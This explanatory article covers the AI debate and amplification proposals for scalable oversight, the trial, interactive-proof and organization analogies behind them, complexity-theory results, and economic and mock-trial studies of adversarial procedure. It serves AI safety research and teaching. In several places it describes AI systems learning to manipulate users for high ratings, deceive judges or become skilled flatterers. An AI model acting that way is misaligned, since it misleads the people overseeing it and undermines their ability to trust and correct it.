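# Courtroom, Interactive-Proof and Bureaucracy Analogies Behind AI Debate and Amplification

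## Debate, amplification and the three comparisons behind them

AI safety via debate and iterated amplification are two proposed methods of scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the parts to copies of an AI system. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018. Supporters and critics have mostly explained them by comparing them to a trial, to a kind of proof in which a weak checker questions a strong prover, or to a large organization that divides its work among people who each see only part of it.

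### What people can and cannot supervise

A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In a game such as Go, a short program can work out who won, but for most useful tasks the signal has to come from people. The simplest way for people to supply it is to demonstrate the task, for example by labelling photographs or steering a robotic gripper towards a block, so that the system learns to imitate them. People can also judge some tasks they can't perform. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person could hardly control the joints remotely but can see whether the flip succeeded. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that he is bad at gymnastics but can still recognize a graceful flip.

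On the hardest tasks, one person can neither do the work alone nor take in enough information to judge how well an AI system does it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy, the security of a large computer network and the advance of science as examples. Outcomes such as economic growth figures do arrive eventually, but they take years, so learning from them is very slow. Developers often settle for a stand-in that they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system that pursues that measure hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) had already described the underlying difficulty, which is that a powerful system ought to improve on human abilities and judgement, so neither imitating people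 nor pleasing them is an adequate goal.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues presented debate as a continuation of this progression. If an answer's flaw is too subtle for a person to notice, a second AI system could point it out. But the person may be no better at telling whether the alleged flaw is real, in which case someone has to look for flaws in the criticism, and then in the criticism of that criticism. Debate ends this regress by having two agents answer each other until the person knows enough to decide. The simplest version of the game has five steps.

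1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each maximizes its own probability of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, for which Irving and colleagues suggested "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their running example, two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. By then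 the judge has learned about the passport problem and its solution without having to think of either.

This procedure is for training. The agents play against copies of themselves, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did, and a model trained to predict human verdicts usually replaces the judge. After training, an agent can stop at step 2 and just give its answer. Debate can also be used when an answer is too long for anyone to read. Irving's example in the interview was a 300-page book with one malicious argument in the middle, where the opposing agent can win by pointing to that passage.

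Whether the game rewards honesty depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it is true, they hoped, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither agent gains by changing only its own. They also hoped that self-play would come close to such an equilibrium and produce agents about as capable as those trained without safety measures.

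Debate is supposed to favor the honest side because one lie commits the liar to more. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a debate about whether quantum computers could solve every problem in a certain large class, in which two people who knew the subject argued before a judge who did not. A debater who misstates a definition loses immediately, because the opponent can point to the correct one on Wikipedia. A subtler liar stays vague until the opponent asks for the algorithm, and then has to make one up. The opponent can then question its details until the dispute comes down to algebra that the judge can check.

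Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical matter, and it could fail for some judges or some questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described debate as able to amplify good or bad judgment. A judge who drops a prejudice once somebody exposes it will reach better verdicts with the debaters' help than alone. A judge who welcomes any argument that confirms a prejudice will reward debaters for supplying such arguments, and training may then produce skilled flatterers. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, but they offered this as an intuition and did not know whether people are above it. In one of their informal debates, a layperson who watched misunderstood the question, which came from theoretical computer science, and took the liar for the honest debater. The honest debater never noticed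 the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate they let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed that problem. Two informal debates are thin evidence about honesty, but they suggest that a detail of the rules can matter a great deal.

Amplification is aimed at the same hard tasks as debate but has no opponent. A person splits a question into easier ones, has copies of the current AI system answer them, and combines the answers. Distillation then trains a single model to give the combined answer directly, which produces a better system for the next round.

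Irving and colleagues wrote that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. In the interview, Irving gave an account of debate's origin that did not involve courts. He had been imagining an AI system that explains its answers, then another that explains the explanations, and so on. This seemed ridiculous to him until DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how much a program can gain by searching through possible moves in a game. If each system's job is to find flaws in the work of the one before it, the chain becomes a zero-sum game, and machine learning is good at those.

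### A trial, a proof and an organization

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI blog post announcing the paper, Amodei and Irving introduced the courtroom comparison. They wrote that a person who understands less than the agents may still recognize the better argument, "similar to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". The paper was more guarded and listed differences from trials, among them that each agent picks its own answer to defend. Irving and colleagues still called adversarial debates between people "a useful analogy" and singled out legal argument, where experts have to explain details to trial judges and juries with no knowledge of the field. They wanted guidance from the comparison, since a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

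In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a 2023 talk about his research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Samuel Bowman defended the courtroom comparison on other grounds. An audience member had objected that people seeking the truth do not usually ask anyone to argue for a position they do not hold. The questioner thought peer review, where an author defends a sincere claim and a reviewer probes it, was a better model. Bowman replied that such arrangements work for people because one can be confident that the author believes the claim. Nobody should assume this of a language model, so the supervisor's position is closer to "a criminal trial where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect". This is a good reason to have an opponent, but it is not enough on its own to expect correct verdicts.

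The comparison with proofs comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover, and well-chosen questions let the verifier catch a false claim without redoing the prover's work. In a debate, the judge resembles the verifier and the agents resemble two opposing provers. In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote about complexity classes but did not use the term "interactive proof". Later work has kept the connection to the theory prominent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) was motivated by the principle that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. Bowman was wary of relying on verification alone, because if one model writes an argument and a person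 checks it, the check works only if the person's reasoning is close to infallible. He wanted both a judge who holds out for a fully satisfactory case and an opponent who attacks it.

Amplification resembles an organization because both divide work. In a 2016 essay, Christiano proposed studying how a group of many copies of one person, each thinking for an hour, could outperform that person, and called this, in some sense, "the fully general problem of organizing human collaborations". Christiano and colleagues compared coordinating AI copies to running a team and gave reasons it should be easier. The collaboration need not be efficient, because any improvement gives the next round of training something to learn from. Copies can work one after another when a task is hard to split into parallel jobs. Copies trained only to solve the problem they are given should also have no office politics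 or conflicting preferences.

### P, NP and PSPACE

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, a completed Sudoku grid of any size is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to fill in every large one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. It contains NP because a computer can try every solution in turn, reusing the same memory each time. PSPACE also includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and predicting a physical process over exponentially many steps, provided that the description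 of its state stays small throughout. Most theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues matched complexity classes to forms of supervision. Demonstration corresponds to P, because the person can produce the answers, and judging a finished answer corresponds to NP. For debate, they replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the agents unlimited computing power. Optimal play over polynomially many statements can then answer any question in PSPACE, essentially because solving a long two-player game is a PSPACE problem. Amplification also reaches PSPACE, by splitting questions into subquestions to a polynomial depth.

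They wrote that the arguments are "analogies only" because they did not expect any practical learning algorithm to master all of PSPACE. The theorem is still a reason for hope, because in theory a weak judge need not hold the system back, and the remaining limits would lie in the models and in the developers' ability to train them. They also acknowledged that the judge in the theorem never makes an error. Irving repeated the caveat in the interview a year later and said that finding out whether a human judge is good enough would mostly require trying it.

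### Suggesting a design and supporting it

A comparison can be used just to suggest a design, by drawing attention to a feature that an engineer could copy. The likeness can then be quite loose. AlphaGo helped to suggest debate, although arguing about public policy is not much like playing Go. But if a comparison is offered as evidence that the design will work, whatever makes the older case succeed must also be present in the new one.

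Irving and colleagues treated the comparison between debate and trials as only suggestive, but Christiano and colleagues used the comparison between amplification and organizations as evidence. The key assumption of their method is that a person can coordinate several copies of a system to do better than one copy. They observed that human organizations often far outperform individuals, and described this as "supporting our key assumption". Their argument relies heavily on this analogy because their experiments do not test the assumption. In those experiments, a hand-written algorithm split up five toy problems, and they said the results shed no light on whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Companies do show that groups can achieve what individuals cannot, but their employees also have years of training and share a lot of context. If that explains their success, we should expect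 less of copies that each see only a fragment of the task.

Assessing one of these comparisons means finding out which feature the AI proposal took from it, what people expected as a result, and what happened when researchers tested that expectation. Debate took from the courtroom the idea of an opponent with a motive to expose falsehoods. People therefore expect a judge who hears both sides to pick the true answer more often than a judge who hears a single advocate. Researchers can test this by giving some judges two debaters and others only one.

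Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people in every role. Language models could not yet argue well enough at the time. They also explained why good tests are hard to set up. The experimenters must know the right answer without the judge knowing it, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, but there must be some facts the judge can check. The full argument should be too long to fit into the debate, or the honest side could write out a proof. Giveaways such as tone of voice must not decide the result. The debaters also need practice, since honesty might win among novices only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. Debate is meant for questions with no independent source of truth, so every test has to use substitute questions whose answers are known.

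## Interactive proofs and why a short debate can settle a large question

Experiments on debate need questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Complexity theorists avoid this requirement by replacing the human judge with a computer program and proving what it can learn from more powerful parties it has no reason to trust. They had studied such arrangements for decades before anyone proposed AI debate. Their results explain how a judge who reads a few dozen statements could settle a question that depends on billions of facts, but only under conditions that human judges and trained models may not meet.

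### A limited verifier and an untrusted prover

When the answer to an NP problem is yes, a short proof exists that a verifier can check quickly. Suppose a prover claims that three colors are enough to color a network's points so that no two linked points match. Showing the coloring proves the claim, because the verifier can check every link. If three colors are not enough, nobody knows a similarly short way to prove it. In the 1980s Babai, and separately Goldwasser and her colleagues, extended the idea of a proof by letting the verifier toss coins, question the prover and accept some risk of error.

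The verifier in an interactive proof has polynomial time, and the prover has unlimited computing power. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, set two conditions for a procedure to count as an interactive proof:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with a probability above 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover of any kind convinces the verifier with a probability above 1/3.

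These fractions aren't special, because the verifier can repeat the procedure and take the majority answer, which makes an error as unlikely as she likes.

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. Theorists generally believed it was not much larger than NP until Lund and colleagues found an interactive proof for the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the grid uses 0s and 1s to record which of N boys and N girls are willing to dance together, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone with a willing partner.

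The verifier is called Vanna and the prover Pat. Pat claims that the permanent of the grid is some number s. Vanna asks him for the permanents of the N smaller grids that determine it, and checks that his answers combine to give s. If s is false, at least one answer must be false too. She cannot follow up every answer, because each smaller grid breaks up into still smaller ones, so she merges the claims two at a time. She asks Pat for a polynomial that gives the permanent at every point on a line through two of the grids, picks a point on the line at random, and makes him defend the value there.

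If Pat is lying, Pat has to send a false polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree N or less agree at no more than N points. Vanna picks from more than N! points (N! is the product of all whole numbers up to N), so she almost certainly picks one where the false polynomial is wrong, which leaves Pat with a false claim after each merger. Eventually the grid shrinks to a single number, which Vanna can check herself. For a 10-by-10 grid, the probability that a lie goes undetected is below 1 in 3,600.

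In December 1989, within two weeks of this result, Adi Shamir used the same technique to construct interactive proofs for every problem in PSPACE. Polynomial memory is enough to calculate how often the best possible prover would succeed, so theorists already knew that IP could not be larger than PSPACE. Shamir's result therefore proved that IP = PSPACE.

### Provers who disagree

An interactive proof has one prover, while debate has two agents. The closest match to debate in complexity theory is the alternating machine, which predates interactive proofs. *Alternation* (1981) describes this machine as having two kinds of branching step. At an existential step, the machine accepts if at least one possible continuation leads to acceptance. At a universal step, it accepts only if all of them do. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in that paper that alternating machines running in polynomial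 time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, retold this result as a game. Two players with unlimited computing power make opposite claims about a question and "argue" for polynomially many rounds. A polynomial-time referee reads the transcript and decides who is right. The debate game is the same, except that its judge is human. In an interactive proof, coin tosses replace the opponent. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *IP = PSPACE*, explain that a prover who faces random questions can settle the same problems as one who faces a clever adversary.

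Theorists had compared the game to public debates. In lecture slides for an MIT course, Sudan (2003) asked how voters with polynomial time should choose between election candidates. The voters can decide questions in P if the candidates may not campaign, in NP if each candidate hands out one fixed statement, and in PSPACE if the candidates hold a full debate. Earlier, in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to listen to more than a few randomly chosen sound bites. They proved that such a voter can still decide every question in PSPACE with high probability. But the candidates must first put their statements into a special mathematical code, and no human judge could follow a debate in that form.

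Feigenbaum noted that the class of problems a debate can settle stays the same under many changes to the rules, as long as both players see everything. Secrecy can change the class, as Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 with games in which the referee questions each player privately. With one round of questions, these games still reach only PSPACE, but with polynomially many rounds they reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A verifier can go further, to NEXP, by keeping cooperating provers apart, and cross-examination in AI debate builds on that result.

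Debate has a technical reason to use two agents when a computation depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the theorem IP = PSPACE no longer holds if the computation depends on a black box, something that returns answers without showing how it reached them. Vanna's random questions work because she can turn the whole computation into polynomials, but nobody can write down a polynomial for a person's opinion on whether a contract clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a limited verifier can still check computations that use a black box if two provers compete. Bowman wanted an opponent for a different reason, which was that one cannot trust a model's motives.

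### From H(q) to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues built their theorem from simpler games, with the judge written as a polynomial-time program H that outputs 1 for true and 0 for false. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

1. H(q): the judge answers the question q alone, which covers the problems in P. Training a model to imitate these answers can remove random slips but cannot otherwise improve on the judge.
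2. ∃x H(q, x): one agent looks for a statement x that makes the judge say yes. This covers NP and corresponds to reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and a judge rates the results.
3. ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): Alice makes a statement x, and Bob gives a reply y. Alice is right if some statement of hers wins against every possible reply.
4. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. A fixed number of turns gives one level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that starts with P and NP.
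5. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE.

In the vacation debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge can only tell which of the two is better. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win. With Bob's reply, two statements and a single comparison by the judge are therefore enough to find the best place on Earth.

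Irving and colleagues took the last step from a textbook, and Sudan's slides show how it works. A computation with little memory can run for an enormous number of steps, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is short. Suppose Alice claims that a computation reaches the answer yes after 2^100 steps, about 10^30. She states what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, her account of at least one half of the computation must be false, and Bob picks that half. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they are arguing about one step, which the judge can check. Alice's snapshots correspond to ∃ and Bob's choices to ∀. The game cannot decide anything beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work through all the possible debates one after another, reusing the same memory.

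### One path through the tree

All the debates that could follow from a question form a tree, with a branch for every possible statement. If the debaters can choose between ten statements at each of twenty turns, the tree contains 10^20 debates. The judge reads only one of them. Irving and colleagues argued that this one debate is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose its statements.

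Condon and colleagues defined a strategy as the part of the tree left once a player has fixed a response to everything the opponent might do. A pair of strategies, one for each player, has exactly one path in common, and that path is the debate. If Alice's answer is right, she has a strategy that wins on every path Bob can steer her into, and if it is wrong, Bob has such a strategy against her. When both play as well as possible, the one path they produce therefore gives the same result as evaluating the whole tree. The judge can ignore the objections Bob did not raise, because he would have raised them if they were better than the ones he chose.

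Go works the same way. Which opening move is best depends on the entire tree of possible games, so a novice who sees a move by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go by self-play, cannot tell whether it is good. The novice can ask another copy of the program for the best countermove, then for an answer to that, and so on until the game is over and they only have to count the score. Irving and colleagues added that an amateur can watch one game between two professionals and guess which is the better player without understanding their moves, though the better player sometimes makes mistakes and loses.

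A debate stays short only if the agents stick to one line of argument. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob has named Bali, she should lose, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. An agent also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might find this second rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be moved by the other. The rule also works poorly when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence, because one doubtful piece does little to weaken the case. For such cases, they suggested that agents state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated.

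### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a debate about the number of primes up to some limit. If the limit is 16, there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. At each step she must say how many primes lie in each half of the disputed range, and her two figures must add up to the number she is defending. Bob then challenges a half where her figure is false.

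| Disputed range | Alice's total | Her figures for the two halves | True figures | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | neither is prime | 9 |

After four splits, Alice has to say that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3, and Bob wins. The judge has done four additions and tested one number instead of sixteen. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by claiming five in 1–8, but Bob would have challenged that part instead. If she had claimed six at the start, she could have given true figures at every split, and Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

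The work that debate saves the judge grows quickly with the limit. Twenty splits are enough for all numbers up to about a million, and 100 splits for all numbers up to 2^100. The best method Irving and colleagues knew for counting the primes up to 2^100 takes roughly 2^50 steps, about a million billion. Debate moves this work from the judge to the agents, who still have to know the counts. An honest agent may not have enough computing power to do it, which is a serious problem for debate.

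Agents can debate the average of a large dataset in the same way, by repeatedly halving the dataset. Irving and colleagues pointed out that even this simple statistic then takes many turns to debate, and that the judge has to understand how the agents specify each subset.

### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge that follows a fixed procedure without error. Real debates meet none of these conditions. In slides for a 2024 talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that human judgement is noisy and expensive, and that the honest side has to find its arguments with limited computing power while the dishonest side may have more. In response, they designed protocols that replace the 2018 game.

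Training cannot produce perfect play, so the behavior of nearly perfect debaters matters. Irving and colleagues hoped that such agents would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed an argument, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". Training might also go in circles. Two agents could learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One could then start lying again and win for a while.

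The judge is the weakest point of the comparison, because people are not fixed procedures. Irving and colleagues were concerned about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both agents accept and the judge does not, and a debate that follows a single path gives him little room to defend it. They suggested remedies to test in experiments, such as taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who show less of the bias, and training judges.

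Even an unbiased judge may not understand the debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they argue until they reach a single inference about objects that the judge cannot define. If the inference has a simple enough form, the judge can still check it, much as one can check a syllogism about unfamiliar animals. Alice can't then switch to another lemma, because she claimed that this one was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a step that only looks logical, and a person who can follow only three statements at a time may lose track of a debate of a hundred, though a computer program judging in the same piecemeal way would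 not.

The halving argument can check a long simulation if each step has only one possible result, but it can fail when the steps are random. Suppose the simulation tosses a fair coin 100 times and Alice claims that every toss came up heads. Bob can challenge any half he likes, but the dispute always ends at a single toss, where heads is plausible, even though the probability of the whole sequence is 1 in 2^100. Bob could point to the share of heads as evidence against her, but Irving and colleagues doubted that every misleading simulation can be exposed by a statistic like this. Making the random numbers part of the question removes the randomness, and the theorem then applies again. But they thought that real agents would probably be unable to learn the resulting game, especially for chaotic systems, and they left the problem open.

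### Debates that end too soon

Short debates can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to human psychology. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyzed a simple model called feature debate. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer, then take turns revealing features, N each. They never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalize them. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly on each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

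If the question depends on N features or fewer, the best answer for both debaters is the true one, because either can reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the error can, in the worst case, be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey built three types of question that cause such failures.

A question is unfair when one side needs more turns than the other. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts are sound, each part has an even chance of being sound, and each debater has five turns. All ten are in fact sound, but the honest debater can reveal only five, and the other debater talks about something else. The judge puts the chance that the machine works at 1/32, or about 3%, because the remaining five parts must all be sound too.

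In an unstable debate, every new fact can reverse the answer. If the question is whether an odd or an even number of features equal 1, each 1 reverses the answer. A judge who expects most features to be 0 will be confident after every turn but change sides whenever another 1 appears.

A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's estimate drops sharply, and the opponent has to use a turn to present the solution. In the vacation debate, the late passport and the expedited service are an example. If the solution has several parts, the honest side needs several turns to answer one easy objection.

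Developers could detect some of these failures. Kovařík and Carey showed that if speaking last is a large advantage in feature debate, the outcome is probably far from the truth, so developers could run the same debate in both orders and compare the results. Irving and colleagues had suggested asking the judge for an opinion after each statement, since a debate that still swings back and forth at the end has not settled the question. But the debate about the machine with ten parts would pass both tests. The order of speaking makes no difference, and the judge's estimate rises slowly from about 0.1% to about 3% without ever swinging back, even though the true answer is 100%.

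Debates do better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. The strengths of the arguments then add up on a logarithmic scale of odds, their order does not matter, and each debater uses its strongest ones. The judge's error depends on the arguments each side had no time to make. Suppose one side has arguments of strength 3, 2, 2 and 2 and the other has arguments of strength 4 and 1. With two turns each, both sides reach 5 and the judge is undecided, but all the evidence favors the first side by 9 to 5, which on this scale is a probability of 98%. Short debates therefore put a case made of many moderate arguments at a disadvantage. Debates reach approximate answers sooner if the features differ in importance. Kovařík and Carey proved that the error shrinks steadily as the debate gets longer in a version where each feature matters at most half as much as the one before and each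 turn reveals one binary digit of a feature.

Their debaters can only reveal facts, but real debaters can also make claims that they then have to defend, which Kovařík and Carey thought was probably critical to debate's success. In the prime-counting example, Alice and Bob would need sixteen turns each to guarantee the right answer if they could only reveal whether individual numbers are prime. Four splits are enough when Alice has to state a total and figures for each half that add up to it. If the total is false, at least one half's figure must be false too, and so on down to a single number. The results for feature debate are therefore too pessimistic about questions that split up as neatly as counting does. On other questions, debaters may do no better than in the model.

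Real debaters could also admit that a debate is too short to settle the question. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent for pleading ignorance, but only if it can defend the plea. Suppose the agents have 100 moves to settle who would win a much longer game, and Alice says that 100 moves are not enough. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If she lasts 100 moves, she has shown that the question is too deep for the debate. Developers would notice if a judge accepted such pleas too easily, because the judge would never learn anything. They might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer when it should have pleaded ignorance, and its opponent could not prove that the confidence was misplaced.

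## Courts as a model for debate

Courts rely on fallible people to decide between parties who know more than they do and want to win. This is much closer to the situation of a person judging two AI systems than the theorem behind debate, which assumes perfect players and an error-free judge.

### Who gathers the evidence

In adversarial procedure, which is usual in England, the United States and other common-law countries, the two sides control the evidence. Each side's lawyers investigate the case, choose their own witnesses and bring out the facts that help their client. The other side then questions those witnesses to weaken their testimony. A lay jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides based on what the two sides presented. Rules of evidence keep some relevant material, such as many second-hand reports, from the jury because jurors might give it too much weight. The burden of proof determines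 who loses when the evidence leaves doubt. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a claimant in most civil cases only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, Latin America and Japan, the court investigates the case. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes how this works at a criminal trial. The trial judge receives a file that summarizes what each witness knows, lets the witness tell the story freely, and then asks most of the questions. The lawyers may ask a few more at the end. American lawyers ordinarily rehearse testimony with their witnesses, a practice that comes close to a crime in continental Europe.

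Damaska saw drawbacks in both methods. A trial judge who has read the file starts the hearing with a theory of the case and may be more receptive to testimony that fits it. Jurors can suspend judgment for longer, but they hear only what at least one side wants them to hear, so a fact that hurts both sides' cases may never come up. Hostile questioning can make a reliable witness look doubtful, and it makes verdicts worse unless there are safeguards in Fluet and Lanzi's model in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*. Jurors also have to sit through the trial without asking questions, even when one answer would clear up their confusion. Irving and Askell met the same problem in their informal debates and solved it by letting the judge ask questions.

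### When opposing advocates bring out the truth

Economists have worked out conditions under which partisans reveal the truth. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered a party who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A decision maker who knows this can assume the worst about anything left out. A seller whose product scores 9 out of 10 will then publish the score, because buyers would otherwise assume something lower. A seller with an 8 has to publish for the same reason, and so on down the scale, until buyers can infer that any unpublished score is the lowest. This argument requires very skeptical buyers, but Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can replace skepticism. If two parties both know the facts and want opposite decisions, each reveals whatever the other would like to hide, and even a naive decision maker ends up well informed.

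In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the case with a single informed party in the laboratory. Receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders left out, so senders did not always disclose their information. Behavior moved slowly towards full disclosure when the experimenters revealed the withheld information after each round. This supports having an opponent, but it also suggests that judges in AI debates will not become skeptical just by judging, since nobody can tell them afterwards what they missed on the questions debate is meant for.

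Real parties may be silent out of ignorance. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two interested parties. Listening to them was strictly better, even if the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof on the party who is more likely to have evidence.

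Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The claimant has a 90% chance of holding proof of the truth, whichever way it points, and the respondent has a 30% chance. Each shows the proof only if it helps their own case. If neither shows anything, the arbitrator should reject the claim, because the claimant would probably have shown proof if it were true. This rule gives the right decision 95% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone, finds proof 60% of the time and otherwise guesses is right 80% of the time. An arbitrator who listens to the parties but tosses a coin when both are silent is also right only 80% of the time, so the whole advantage in this example depends on drawing the right inference from the claimant's silence.

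Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why one neutral investigator may not search both sides of a question as two advocates would. They assumed that nobody can observe the effort put into investigating, and that pay can depend only on the decision reached. For example, a search on either side might find evidence 60% of the time, with evidence on both sides cancelling out and leaving things as they are. An investigator who earns a bonus for any change then has a 60% chance of earning it after searching one side, but only a 48% chance after searching both, because the second piece of evidence often cancels the first. A bonus for leaving things as they are wouldn't help, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing. If two advocates are each paid only when their own side wins, both have a reason to search. This fits AI debate well, because training rewards a debater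 based on the judge's verdict and nobody can see how hard it looked for the truth.

Other models are less favorable to advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that relies on each side's most favorable piece of evidence with a neutral court that averages a sample. Neither is always more accurate, because the parties have better information but the neutral court has no bias. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that an additional informed party can even leave the decision maker worse off when disclosing evidence is costly, because each party then discloses less if it expects the other to disclose more. Debaters with only a few turns arguably face such a cost, since each fact they present takes the place of another.

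### Mock trials

In 1972 the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and Allan Lind asked college students to decide whether a man in a tavern brawl had used more force than self-defense allowed. The students heard fifty statements, half favoring each side. In the adversarial version, one person read the statements for the prosecution and another read those for the defense. In the inquisitorial version, a single person read all fifty. The experimenters had led half the students to expect that the defendant was guilty, and these students convicted more often after hearing one reader than two. Among the other students, the number of readers made no significant difference.

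Damaska accepted this finding but denied that it was about reaching the truth. The students took every statement as given, so they never had to decide whether a witness was reliable. The case also had no right answer, and the students who followed their bias may have been correct. The single reader was unlike a continental trial judge, who asks the questions. Damaska added that avoiding false convictions and making fewer errors overall are separate aims. Developers who use debate face a similar choice, because approving a dangerous plan may be far worse than rejecting a safe one.

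Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers instead. In their experiment, 104 first-year law students investigated a similar brawl by buying facts, each more expensive than the last. The experimenters told half of the students to advance a client's interests, with pay tied partly to the verdict, and the other half to help the court reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of favorable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

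Defenders of adversarial procedure say that partisans investigate more thoroughly, but in this experiment they did so only when the evidence was against them. When 25% of the facts favored the partisans' side, partisan students bought about 26 facts on average and neutral students about 20. When 50% or 75% did, the difference was not significant. Lind and colleagues then paired the students and compared the facts each pair had found with those it passed on to the court.

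| Evidence found that favors side A | Passed on by two neutral lawyers | Passed on by a partisan for A and a neutral lawyer | Passed on by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

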